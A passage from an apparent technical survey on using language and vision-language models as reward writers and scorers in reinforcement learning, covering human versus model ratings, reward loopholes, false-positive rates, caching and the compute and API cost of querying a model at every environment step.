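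Replacing the model-written metrics with human-defined ones raised the four-legged robot's average running speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and reduced the quadcopter's distance from 0.75 to 0.46. It made little difference for the humanoid and the cabinet, and the pole did slightly worse. All five goals have an obvious measure, such as speed or distance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can write a good metric for something vague. Like reward code, a metric in code can use only the recorded variables. If the model misunderstands the goal, the reward and the metric may contain the same mistake.

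### People's ratings of high-scoring policies

BIRD checked whether high benchmark scores mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of policies without knowing which method had produced each policy. They rated how fully the policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same episodes, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

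| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The researchers take the two low correlations as a sign that visual checks are unreliable. The ratings in Assistax, where a robot arm assists a patient, fit this interpretation, since people rated the policies too highly. The arm reaches the patient and holds a plausible pose, but viewers often can't see from the video whether the tool touches the right spot.

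On HumanoidBench, the problem seems to be the benchmark's own reward for walking, which people wrote. It is based on staying upright and moving forward at the right speed, but the raters didn't accept the resulting movements as walking. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned about as much as the learned policies, so the reward itself has a loophole.

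In another rollout, a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. It scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A real patient would have suffered severe pain. The reference reward includes a term for contact force, but that term evidently did not outweigh the others.

Both raters co-wrote the study, so they knew its purpose. They agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54), so small differences in naturalness ratings mean little. The conclusion about the humanoids is safer, because 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale.

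Claude Opus 5, the VLM judge in BIRD, rated weak policies about as close to their benchmark scores as the human raters did. For high-scoring policies, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. An unsupervised search may therefore get a less useful signal as its policies improve.

### Giving the judge more than video

BIRD's judge receives 20 frames from a rollout that usually lasts 500 or 1,000 steps. That is one frame every 25 to 50 steps, so a brief blow can fall between two frames. Even a frame that captures the contact shows only a tool touching an arm, which can look much the same at 3 newtons and at 3,000. To estimate speed, the judge has to infer how far the robot moved and how much time passed between frames.

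BIRD therefore proposes giving the judge relevant data from the simulator, such as velocity when the task is about speed. The Gran Turismo experiments support this. Ma and colleagues asked ten people familiar with the game to compare pairs of agents by video. The model's choices matched theirs 63% of the time with video alone, 71% with driving data alone, and 74% with both. People agreed with each other 79% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

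RDA's judge receives the values of the reward terms, so if the reward has no term for force, the judge misses force too. Raw simulator data can fill this gap if someone includes the right variables.

Giving the judge more data may not be enough. The judge in ERA-U, BIRD's own unsupervised method, also received simulator data, but in the human study, no method produced policies that were consistently successful and natural on Assistax and HumanoidBench.

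### How much readable code helps

People can read reward code, which is a clear advantage over a score from a neural network. Someone who wants a gentle robot can check whether a program penalises force at all. But a term's name can be misleading. In Lee and colleagues' revised package reward, `bilateral_contact` measures how close each hand is to a single point at the centre of the back of the box, not whether the hand touches the box. Under the published formula, a hand hovering one centimetre behind that point scores about 0.94, while a palm pressed flat against the box 30 centimetres to the side scores about 0.22.

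Weights are even harder to judge by reading. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see descriptions and pseudocode for every term, clips showing which landings an expert preferred, and the total reward each clip would earn under their weights.

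Five participants worked with this information alone, and agents trained on their rewards touched down on the landing pad in 20% of test runs. The other six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient after each change, and their agents succeeded in 63%. The groups are so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the first group's average and standard error are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did, even though these participants had advanced degrees and could read every term.

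The earlier *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with 11 practitioners who only chose between finished rewards for the food-and-water world. They were 41% more successful at picking rewards that train good policies when they saw the coefficient than when they saw the reward functions alone. Computing the coefficient requires someone to compare rollouts first, but not a new training run for each reward.

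LLM-written rewards may be especially hard to tell apart by reading. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of their generated racing rewards to match one of the best, the correlation with it rose to nearly 1. The rewards had very similar components, so much of the difference between them was in the weights.

A reader also needs to know the training setup. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that only one of ten papers on self-driving fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

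Readable code is more useful once someone has seen the behaviour and knows what to look for. After the robot pushed the box with its torso, it was easy to find the terms that rewarded moving the box and make them depend on the hands. In the Gran Turismo experiments, the person also commented on the winner's driving and let GPT-4o change the code.

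## Letting the model score behaviour directly

The vision-language models in the last section evaluated finished policies. A model's evaluations can also serve as the reward, so that the policy trains on the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

### From an answer to a number

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, set out the basic recipe. Their prompt joins four pieces of text:

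1. a description of the task
2. the user's objective, given as a few examples or a short phrase
3. an account of what the agent did, which a small program writes from the recorded states and actions
4. a question asking whether this behaviour meets the objective

GPT-3 answers the question. A second small program turns "Yes" into 1 and "No" into 0, and the training algorithm uses that number like any other reward. With a vision-language model (VLM), images or video can replace the written account.

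Systems differ in what they score and how. For the arm that has to lift a cube to a marker, a model could view a whole episode and judge once at the end whether the arm succeeded, which gives a sparse reward. It could instead rate every move, which gives a dense reward but bases each rating on very little information. A third option, which needs no written answer, uses two neural networks to turn the goal and the current observation into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The reward is the similarity between the two embeddings.

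### Scoring episodes with GPT-3

Kwon and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. If it rejects, both get nothing. The user might want the agent to reject any offer below 30%, but the prompt gave only examples of good and bad decisions, without stating the rule.

With ten examples, GPT-3 labelled decisions about as well as a small network trained on the same ten. With one example, GPT-3 remained accurate and the network did not, but GPT-3 also had a short explanation, which the network could not read. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67% on average, and the accuracy of the trained agents fell by 28.8%.

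The second test used four two-player matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its prompt described a well-known objective, such as the highest total payoff, and gave no examples. The baseline was the same prompt without the objective.

In the third task, an agent bargained with a partner over books, hats and balls for up to 100 time steps. The user wanted the agent to bargain in a certain style, such as stubborn or competitive, and GPT-3's prompt contained three example negotiations with explanations. The small network would have needed hundreds more examples to label negotiations as accurately as GPT-3 did.

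| Task | GPT-3's labelling accuracy | Agents, baseline reward | Agents, GPT-3 reward | Agents, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The paper's introduction says the method trains agents more accurately than the baseline "by an average of 35%". The gap is 35 percentage points, from 51% to 86%. In the matrix games, the agents were more accurate than the labels because several outcomes can satisfy an objective, and an agent only has to find one.

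Labelling accuracy can also overstate how useful a model's labels are for training. For the "versatile" style, which means never repeating a proposal, the small network labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, yet the agents trained on its labels did much worse. About 70% of the negotiations were not versatile, and the network labelled 96% of them negative. It was usually right but almost never gave the agent a reward to learn from.

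The researchers needed exact definitions of all these objectives to measure accuracy, so a short program could have computed the rewards too. A pilot study with ten people came closer to the intended use. Each person chose a negotiating style, which they could make up themselves (such as "polite"), then picked three sample negotiations and explained whether each one showed that style. The researchers trained one agent with these labels and another with the labels reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the first agent 3.72 for matching their style and the second 1.56. The labels clearly had an effect, but an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline.

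Kwon and colleagues had limited resources for querying GPT-3, so for the first two kinds of game they sent it the questions in batches, saved the answers and used those as rewards, rather than running it in the training loop. This is possible when a game has few situations to label.

### Rating single moves

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model, Vicuna-13B, to rate the movements of a simulated robot arm. A program describes the latest movement in words, using the coordinates of the gripper and the objects. The model, which can call a function that returns distances, works out which phase of the task the arm is in, then judges the movement. "Good move" adds 1 to the environment's reward, "bad move" subtracts 1, and any other answer leaves it unchanged.

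The method is meant to give feedback at every time step, but Chu and colleagues queried the model only every fourth step in their experiments because the calls were slow. After 200,000 training steps, the arm pushed buttons in 70.3% of test episodes, compared with 41.6% for an agent that received only the reward for success. For taking an umbrella out of a stand, the figures were 68.7% and 26.1%.

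The reward sizes were sensible. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so praise can add up to 25 points, while finishing earns 100. The arm can't do better by collecting praise instead of finishing, as the arm that dangled its cube did. But the model based its judgements on coordinates and distances, which reward code could have used directly. Without a comparison with such code, the experiment shows that a dense reward beat a sparse one on two tasks, but provides little evidence about whether a language model is the best source of a dense reward.

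### Rewarding similarity to a goal

In ELLM, the method that Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) describe in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, the language model suggests goals and a simpler calculation decides whether the agent has reached one. At each step, the model receives a caption, a short text describing what the agent observes, and proposes things to do, such as chopping a nearby tree. After the agent acts, another caption describes what happened. The reward is

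r = max cos(E(caption), E(goal)) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

The maximum is over the suggested goals. E is a network that turns a sentence into an embedding, and the cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode.

Du and colleagues used ELLM to help agents explore when they had no other reward. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, their agents reached about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty reached fewer than three, and agents with a perfect list of sensible goals reached about nine. The suggested goals were sensible and achievable 64.9% of the time, but they never included making a wooden pickaxe, so agents never earned a reward for this important step.

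These captions came from the simulator's true state. When the researchers instead used a trained model to caption each action's result, its captions often included achievements that had not happened. Performance fell but remained fairly good.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) scores images directly, without captions. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the embedding of an image of the simulated robot and that of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

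With this reward alone, a humanoid reached a 100% success rate on five of eight poses, including the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the videos and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

The method depended heavily on the model and the graphics. Of four CLIP models, only the largest worked for training the robot to kneel. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate with that model was only 36%. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%.

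Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant parts of the image from the comparison. They added a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and used

R = 1 − ½‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

Here s and g are the embeddings of the image and the goal, scaled to length 1, and proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through the neutral sentence and the goal. With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. As α rises, differences unrelated to the change from "robot" to "kneeling robot" count for less. This brought the rewards closer to human labels for kneeling, especially with the smaller models.

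### Models that score a robot's progress

Although a single image is enough to recognise a pose, it often doesn't show whether a robot is making progress. Newer systems therefore use several images and train a VLM specifically to estimate progress.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLAC, a model that compares two images and estimates how much closer the second is to the goal. Its training labels come from where the images fall in recordings of successful attempts. In a recording of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the 80 remaining frames, so it counts as 50% progress. Reversed pairs count as going backwards, and pairs with the wrong task description count as no progress. On four real-world tasks, a robot trained with VLAC's rewards improved its success rate from about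 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes.

Time is a crude measure of progress, and recordings of successes give a model few examples of failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successes by changing the instruction or cutting the video short, then trained two VLMs to score whole episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). In a test of 22 models on 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores, their larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

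The researchers also trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Average scoring error | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |

In separate simulations, the reward model's accuracy correlated strongly with the policy's success (r = 0.83). Models trained to score progress produced better policies than models trained to give a yes-or-no answer.

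These robots started from policies that already had some skill, whereas *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) started from random policies. Its model reasons in words about recent video frames and gives a progress score from −100 to 100, which is the only reward. Policies learned 24 of 40 tasks that were not in the model's training data. With GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the scorer, they learned fewer than ten, because they quickly found behaviour that the scorer wrongly rated as successful.

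A later comparison was much less favourable to progress scores. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (*RoboStep*, 2026) trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks with five recent progress models, including SOLE-R1. Average success with these models ranged from 4.4% to 11.8%, compared with 8.8% for a plain reward for finishing the task.

Zhang and colleagues' own system reached 49.0%. GPT-5.5 splits each task into steps and writes reward code for each one. A small VLM then checks images to see whether the current step is complete, and if it is, the system switches to the code for the next step. The researchers conclude that VLMs are better at checking single steps than at judging overall progress.

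However, the comparison gave their system a large advantage because its reward code could use the simulator's variables, while the progress models saw only images. In another experiment on a subset of the tasks, the same kind of code reached about 40% with all its terms active at once and no information about steps. Much of the gap may therefore come from the code.

### Why a small error rate matters

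Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its episodes, and a model scores each episode as a success or a failure. The model correctly labels 95% of the successes (its sensitivity) and mislabels 5% of the failures as successes (its false-positive rate). In 1,000 episodes, the agent succeeds 20 times and fails 980 times. The model rewards 19 of the successes and 49 of the failures, so only 19 of the 68 rewards, or about 28%, go to successful episodes.

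Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, since only 20 out of 69 rewards would be deserved. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would raise the deserved share to about 66%. The problem shrinks as the agent improves, so false positives do the most damage early in training. At a success rate of 50%, 95% of the original scorer's rewards would be deserved.

The damage depends on which failures the model accepts. If it accepts them at random, a failure earns 0.05 on average and a success 0.95. Succeeding is still the best policy, and the errors mainly make learning slower and noisier. But the 49 errors might all come from one trick, such as holding the gripper in front of the cube so that the cube looks grasped. If the model always accepts this trick, it earns 1 every time, more than the 0.95 average for a real success. Training then makes the trick more common, and the false-positive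 rate climbs far above 5%. Researchers cannot predict this from an error rate measured on a fixed set of recordings.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by adding mistakes to the check that ends each step. Policies succeeded 94.0% of the time without them, 66.0% when the check rejected 30% of completed steps, and 21.8% when it accepted 30% of incomplete steps. A wrongly rejected step can pass at the next check, but a wrongly accepted one earns a bonus and switches the reward to a step the robot isn't ready for.

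This also makes it risky to query the model too often, because each query is another chance to accept an unfinished step. On the Meta-World tasks, policies succeeded 31.4% of the time with a query every 128 steps and only 12.7% with a query every 16. If each query has an independent 5% chance of accepting an unfinished step, the chance of at least one false acceptance over 512 steps is 19% with the first schedule, which makes 4 queries, and 81% with the second, which makes 32.

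### Noisy rewards in practice

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that rewards from vision-language models (VLMs) can be worse than no extra reward. They gave agents written instructions for three hard games and used similarity scores to reward them for following the instructions. One scorer used only the current frame, while the other, a variant of ELLM, used changes over time. They compared these with DEIR, a method that rewards agents for seeing new things and uses no language.

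| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Current frame, corrected | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Current frame, corrected, with DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Cosine similarity was a major source of false positives. The scorers still gave high scores when the researchers negated an instruction, reversed a recording, swapped the order of two tasks or left one out. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. In a test with artificial errors, small misplaced rewards did more harm than missing rewards.

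The correction, called BiMI, makes the scorer much more reluctant to give rewards:

r = max(1[p ≥ q] − f, 0)

Here p is the similarity score and q is a high threshold, set using examples of instructions that agents carried out. The bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The frequency f is how often the previous policy triggered this instruction's reward. If an instruction seemed fulfilled 30% of the time under that policy, its reward is 0.7 instead of 1, and the agent can receive it only once.

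BiMI tripled the current-frame scorer's result in Minigrid, and in Montezuma's Revenge it worked especially well when combined with DEIR. But in Crafter, even the combination scored far below DEIR alone, so the language rewards were not worth using there, even with BiMI's correction.

Other corrections change how the system gets an answer from the model. *VLAW* (2026) found that a VLM reported success too often when asked directly whether a robot had succeeded. It instead reads the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" and counts a success only when that probability exceeds 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled recordings. A stricter threshold is worth using even if it misses some successes. In the earlier example, if the false-positive rate fell to 1%, about 59% of rewards would go to real successes, even if sensitivity fell to 70%.

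*TOPReward* (2026) also reads such probabilities but uses them as a continuous measure of progress. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, policies trained on it succeeded only 4.5% of the time. *D&A* (2026) addresses models' bias towards predicting success, which leads them to report progress in failed attempts. It has the model describe what happens in the video before grading that description against explicit criteria.

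A noisy reward does not always lead to reward hacking. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents that maximised only a VLM's reward also earned more of the true reward, though the two never matched exactly. The researchers never saw the true reward fall while the VLM's reward kept rising, but they could check this only within their training budget.

### When scoring can do better than code

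A scorer is most useful when people can recognise what they want but can't easily define it. A user can point to a polite negotiation without listing what makes it polite, and "a humanoid robot kneeling" is much shorter than a formula for the angles of every joint. Scoring also works with inputs that have no convenient variables, such as a conversation or a camera image from a real robot.

Zhang and colleagues ran a direct test with two versions of their system. One used a VLM to check images, and the other used coded rules to check the simulator's variables. The rest of the reward was code in both.

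| Type of task | Success with coded rules | Success with VLM checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid objects | 72.1% | 56.6% |
| Hinged or sliding objects | 77.1% | 69.2% |
| Precise placement | 28.3% | 16.5% |
| Tool use | 59.3% | 51.4% |
| Cloth and other soft objects | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| Fluids | 39.5% | 51.9% |

The rules did better wherever positions and distances describe the goal well. The VLM did better on cloth and fluids, where a rule would have to use the positions of many particles to determine whether a fold is finished or a glass is full. Only six of the 75 tasks came from the benchmark for such materials, so the results in these two rows are less certain than the others. On the soft-object tasks, a plain reward for finishing did slightly better than either version, at 35.2%.

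## What it costs to ask at every environment step

A model that scores every step must run each time the simulator advances, which in a fast simulator is tens of thousands of times per second. Whether this is affordable depends on a few numbers, most of which are easy to estimate before training starts.

### A small cost model

The number of queries is

Q = N × f × (1 − h)

The number of queries is Q = N × f × (1 − h), where N is the number of environment steps in training, f is the fraction of steps that need a score from the model, and h, the cache-hit rate, is the share of those steps for which the system has already stored an answer. A system that queries the model at every step and stores nothing has f = 1 and h = 0, so Q = N. Chu and colleagues trained their robot arm for 200,000 steps and queried Vicuna-13B at about every fourth step, so f was about 0.25 and Q was about 50,000. If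 stored answers had covered 60% of those steps, Q would have been about 20,000.

The bill is Q times the price of one query:

cost = Q × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out)

Here t_in and t_out are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token.

For the time, let S be the number of steps per second that the simulator manages alone, and q the number of queries per second that the model answers. If every step waits for its answer, a step takes 1/S seconds of simulation plus 1/q seconds of waiting. The throughput is then

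1 / (1/S + 1/q)

steps per second. The slower part dominates. With S = 1,000 and q = 10, the system runs at 9.9 steps per second, and a simulator ten times as fast would only raise this to 9.99. Running some copies of the environment while others wait improves the throughput to the smaller of S and q, which is at most twice as fast.

### Two billion steps of NetHack

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, trained agents on NetHack, a dungeon game that can take tens or hundreds of thousands of steps to win. The game's short messages, such as "You kill the goblin!", serve as captions. Using one A100 GPU and 48 CPUs, they ran 480 copies of the game and trained the policy at about 32,000 steps per second.

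An 8-billion-parameter language model on a second A100 labelled captions as helpful or unhelpful while training continued without waiting for it. A full run of 2 billion steps took 19 to 20 hours, during which the model labelled about 810,000 captions, equivalent to 0.04% of the steps.

Over 19.5 hours (70,200 seconds), one labelling GPU averages about 11.5 labels per second. At that rate, labelling all 2 billion steps would take about 5.5 years. Finishing in 19.5 hours would take roughly 2,500 such GPUs to serve a single GPU that trains the policy. If each step had to wait for an answer from one labelling GPU, the system would slow from 32,000 steps per second to 11.5.

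The rate of 11.5 comes from one set-up and is not a hardware limit. In that set-up, the model writes out background knowledge about NetHack, then a one-sentence analysis, and only then the label. The background hardly needs to change from one caption to the next, and leaving it out would shorten each answer and let the GPU produce more of them. But adding GPUs may help less than the calculation assumes. When Zheng and colleagues went from one to four older V100 GPUs, the number of labels only about doubled.

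The estimate of 2,500 GPUs could be several times too high or too low without changing the conclusion. A labelling system 100 times as fast would still need 20 days for a run that now takes less than a day. Zheng and colleagues call a query for every observation "computationally infeasible" when there are billions of them, which seems right for NetHack, but many training runs are a thousand times shorter.

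### The same queries in dollars

The NetHack prompt has about 2,100 characters. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, so the prompt is roughly 500 tokens. This estimate assumes the answer adds another 100 tokens.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 5.5*), so one query costs $0.0001, split evenly between the prompt and the answer. Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the same query costs $0.008, or 80 times as much.

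| Steps, one query each | NetHack simulator and policy training | Labelling on one A100 | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 seconds | 14 minutes | $1 | $80 |
| 1 million | 31 seconds | 24 hours | $100 | $8,000 |
| 1 billion | 8.7 hours | 2.7 years | $100,000 | $8 million |

The full NetHack run of 2 billion steps would cost $200,000 with the small model and $16 million with the frontier model. Renting GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model could be cheaper, since the 5.5 GPU-years come to about 48,000 GPU-hours, or $48,000 at an assumed $1 per hour. Training the policy costs about $20 at the same rate. By comparison, in BIRD's searches for reward code, one reward-writing call covered about a million steps.

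Two discounts could lower the bill. Anthropic halves the price of requests that can wait. For Haiku 5.5, it also charges a tenth of the usual input price for text it has recently cached, and nearly all of the NetHack prompt is the same every time. If Anthropic caches prompts this short, a million queries to the small model would cost about $57 instead of $100, and $28 with both discounts. Most of the remaining cost would come from the answer, so the best way to save more is to ask for a shorter one.

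Reasoning, by contrast, raises the cost, because the user pays for it as output. Haiku 5.5 reasons before answering by default, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found no way to switch this off. When he asked it for a vector drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, the answer took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents at the lowest effort setting, and took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents at the highest. A drawing needs many more tokens than a label, so these are not typical costs for a reward. But if a model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each 100-token answer, every dollar amount in the table would be six times as high.

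Prices have been falling quickly. The previous Haiku, released a year earlier, cost ten times as much per token. In Willison's test, the new one split the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the price of processing that text fell closer to eightfold. After another eightfold reduction, a billion queries would still cost about $12,500.

### What different kinds of query cost

The cost also depends on what the model has to do in each query. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, compared three ways to obtain a potential function for potential-based shaping in grid-world games. The language model could write the potential as code, choose between pairs of short recordings, or suggest goals that an agent might pursue. These were the typical costs:

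| Output of the model | Queries | Total with GPT-3.5 | Total with GPT-4 | GPT-4 cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50 | $0.15 | $18 | $0.36 |
| Preferences | 2,000 | $1.50 | $90 | $0.045 |
| Goals | 500 | $0.90 | $54 | $0.108 |

These dollar amounts are out of date, but the relative costs are still informative. A code query cost eight times as much as a preference query, yet code was cheapest overall because it needed so few queries.

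All the queries came before policy training, so a longer training run would not have added any. The same potential could serve several tasks in one environment. If the model had instead judged one preference at each of a million steps, GPT-4 would have cost $45,000 for a single run.

### Small models can be a bottleneck too

Replacing the language model with a much smaller model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues wanted to compare their system with ELLM, which rewards similarity to suggested goals. They planned to avoid querying the language model during training by using a sentence-embedding model to compare each caption with one fixed goal.

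Even this cut throughput about 20-fold when the system could reuse stored embeddings, from 28,000 to 1,400 steps per second on a V100 GPU. Computing each embedding afresh cut it about 100-fold. Running 2 billion steps would take about 17 days with stored embeddings and 83 days without, compared with 20 hours at the original speed.

The researchers therefore used a much simpler calculation, which adds together a stored list of numbers for each word. It was fast enough but could not capture how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Agents whose goal was to collect gold and avoid fighting behaved almost the same as agents with the opposite goal.

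Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller slowdown in their own experiment. Their goal-based version used no language model during policy training, but it had to compute text embeddings to compare the agent's recent history with the stored goals. On one task, training took 25.4 hours with this version, 6.6 hours with the potential written as code, and 6.7 hours with a small network trained on the preferences.

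The slowdown also depends on the simulator's speed. An embedding model that processes 1,500 captions per second would reduce a simulator running at 28,000 steps per second to about 1,400, but would slow one running at 100 steps per second by only about 6%.

### Latency, throughput and price

Latency is the time until one answer arrives, while throughput is the number of answers per second across all queries. Changing one may not change the other, and the price can change independently of both.

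TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Fable 5.2, for example, generates 98 tokens per second. A 100-token answer then takes about a second, ignoring any reasoning and the delay before the first token. A single environment that waits for each answer would need almost 12 days for a million steps. With 480 environments running in parallel, as in the NetHack experiments, a million steps would take about 35 minutes, provided the service can handle 480 queries per second. Each answer would still take about a second, and the million queries would cost $8,000 in both cases.

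If each answer takes L seconds, m parallel environments can use at most m/L answers per second. Adding environments stops helping once the GPUs are fully occupied or requests reach the provider's limit.

Latency is also easier to avoid for rewards than for actions. An agent can't act until its policy has picked an action, but it can take its next step before it has the reward for the last one. PPO, for example, collects many steps before each update. A system can therefore run the policy for a while, send all the new steps to the language model together, and wait once for the answers. This removes most of the latency but doesn't change the number of queries or the bill.

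Batching, or processing many prompts together on a GPU, raises throughput and makes each answer cheaper, though an individual answer may take longer. Anthropic's half-price batch service is different because it returns answers at some later time, so it suits labeling recordings before training starts, but not providing answers needed for the policy's next update.

Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, so a million queries would cost $16,000. This makes sense when an expensive robot would otherwise stand idle waiting for a response. A simulator can get the same benefit by running more environments in parallel, at no extra charge per query.

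Better hardware raises the throughput of a self-hosted model. In the NetHack experiments, the model labelled up to 0.04% of the steps on one A100 GPU, compared with 0.02% on a V100. But better hardware also speeds up simulators, and a faster simulator produces more steps per second for the model to label.

### When it is affordable to ask at every step

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) used language models to choose actions rather than to score them, but the cost is calculated the same way. Their agent makes one call per step, plus one at the start and one at the end of each episode, for a total of K(H + 2) calls over K episodes of H steps. In one short run, an agent that had eight attempts to find a three-digit combination made 40 calls, which cost $0.11 with GPT-4o.

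RiverSwim, a small test problem in which an agent must swim against a current, took 35 episodes of six steps each. Its 280 calls cost $0.90 with GPT-4o and $7.50 with o1-mini, a reasoning model. Even for a problem this small, the researchers shortened the river from six positions to three to save money. At the same cost per step, a million steps would cost about $4,300 with GPT-4o and $36,000 with o1-mini.

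**Slow simulators.** Suppose a detailed simulation of cloth or fluids runs at two steps per second. Adding a model that gives 11.5 answers per second slows it to 1.7 steps per second, a loss of 15%. The slow simulator also limits spending on queries, because a million steps would take nearly six days even without a model.

A physical robot that acts five times per second for ten hours takes 180,000 steps. Scoring every step from a text description would cost $18 with Haiku 5.5 and $1,440 with Fable 5.2. More often, the model will need a camera image, which would double both amounts if it adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt. Even then, Haiku 5.5 would cost little compared with ten hours of robot time and human supervision.

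The food-and-water world has 36 cells and four combinations of hunger and thirst, so it has 144 possible situations. An agent that trains there for 75,000 steps visits the same situations repeatedly. If the reward depends only on the current situation, 144 queries are enough, and h, the share of steps that can reuse a stored answer, is 99.8%.

Captions can make a much larger game repetitive in the same way. In one NetHack variant that kept a single copy of each caption, the collection stopped growing at about 70,000. At the observed rate, one A100 could label that many in under two hours, and Haiku 5.5 could do it for $7. However, the agent in that variant failed to learn and may have seen little of the game. Zheng and colleagues' usual system labelled each caption only once and still collected 810,000 labels. Reusing labels doesn't help with camera images, because two images from a real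 robot are almost never identical.

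## Asking the model less often: stored answers, learned reward models and background labelling

A policy needs a reward at every environment step, but a system can avoid querying the language model each time by reusing an earlier answer or by computing the reward with a small network or a program. These substitutes are fast but sometimes give rewards that the model would not have given.

### Stored answers

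Reusing an answer is safe only if the stored entry records everything the answer depends on. In the task where a robot arm stacks one cube on another and lets go, the caption "the gripper opens" describes success if the cube is in place and failure if the arm is still carrying it. A table indexed by captions stores only one label for both cases.

*TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria et al., 2026) addresses the same problem in storing the outputs of tools, such as terminal commands, that language-model agents use during training. A command's output can depend on the commands before it, so TVCACHE reuses an output only if the agent's entire history of tool calls matches an earlier one. Up to 70% of calls still matched. A robot almost never repeats an entire history of movements, so a reward table needs a shorter key. For the stacking task, the caption plus the current stage of a reward machine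 would probably be enough.

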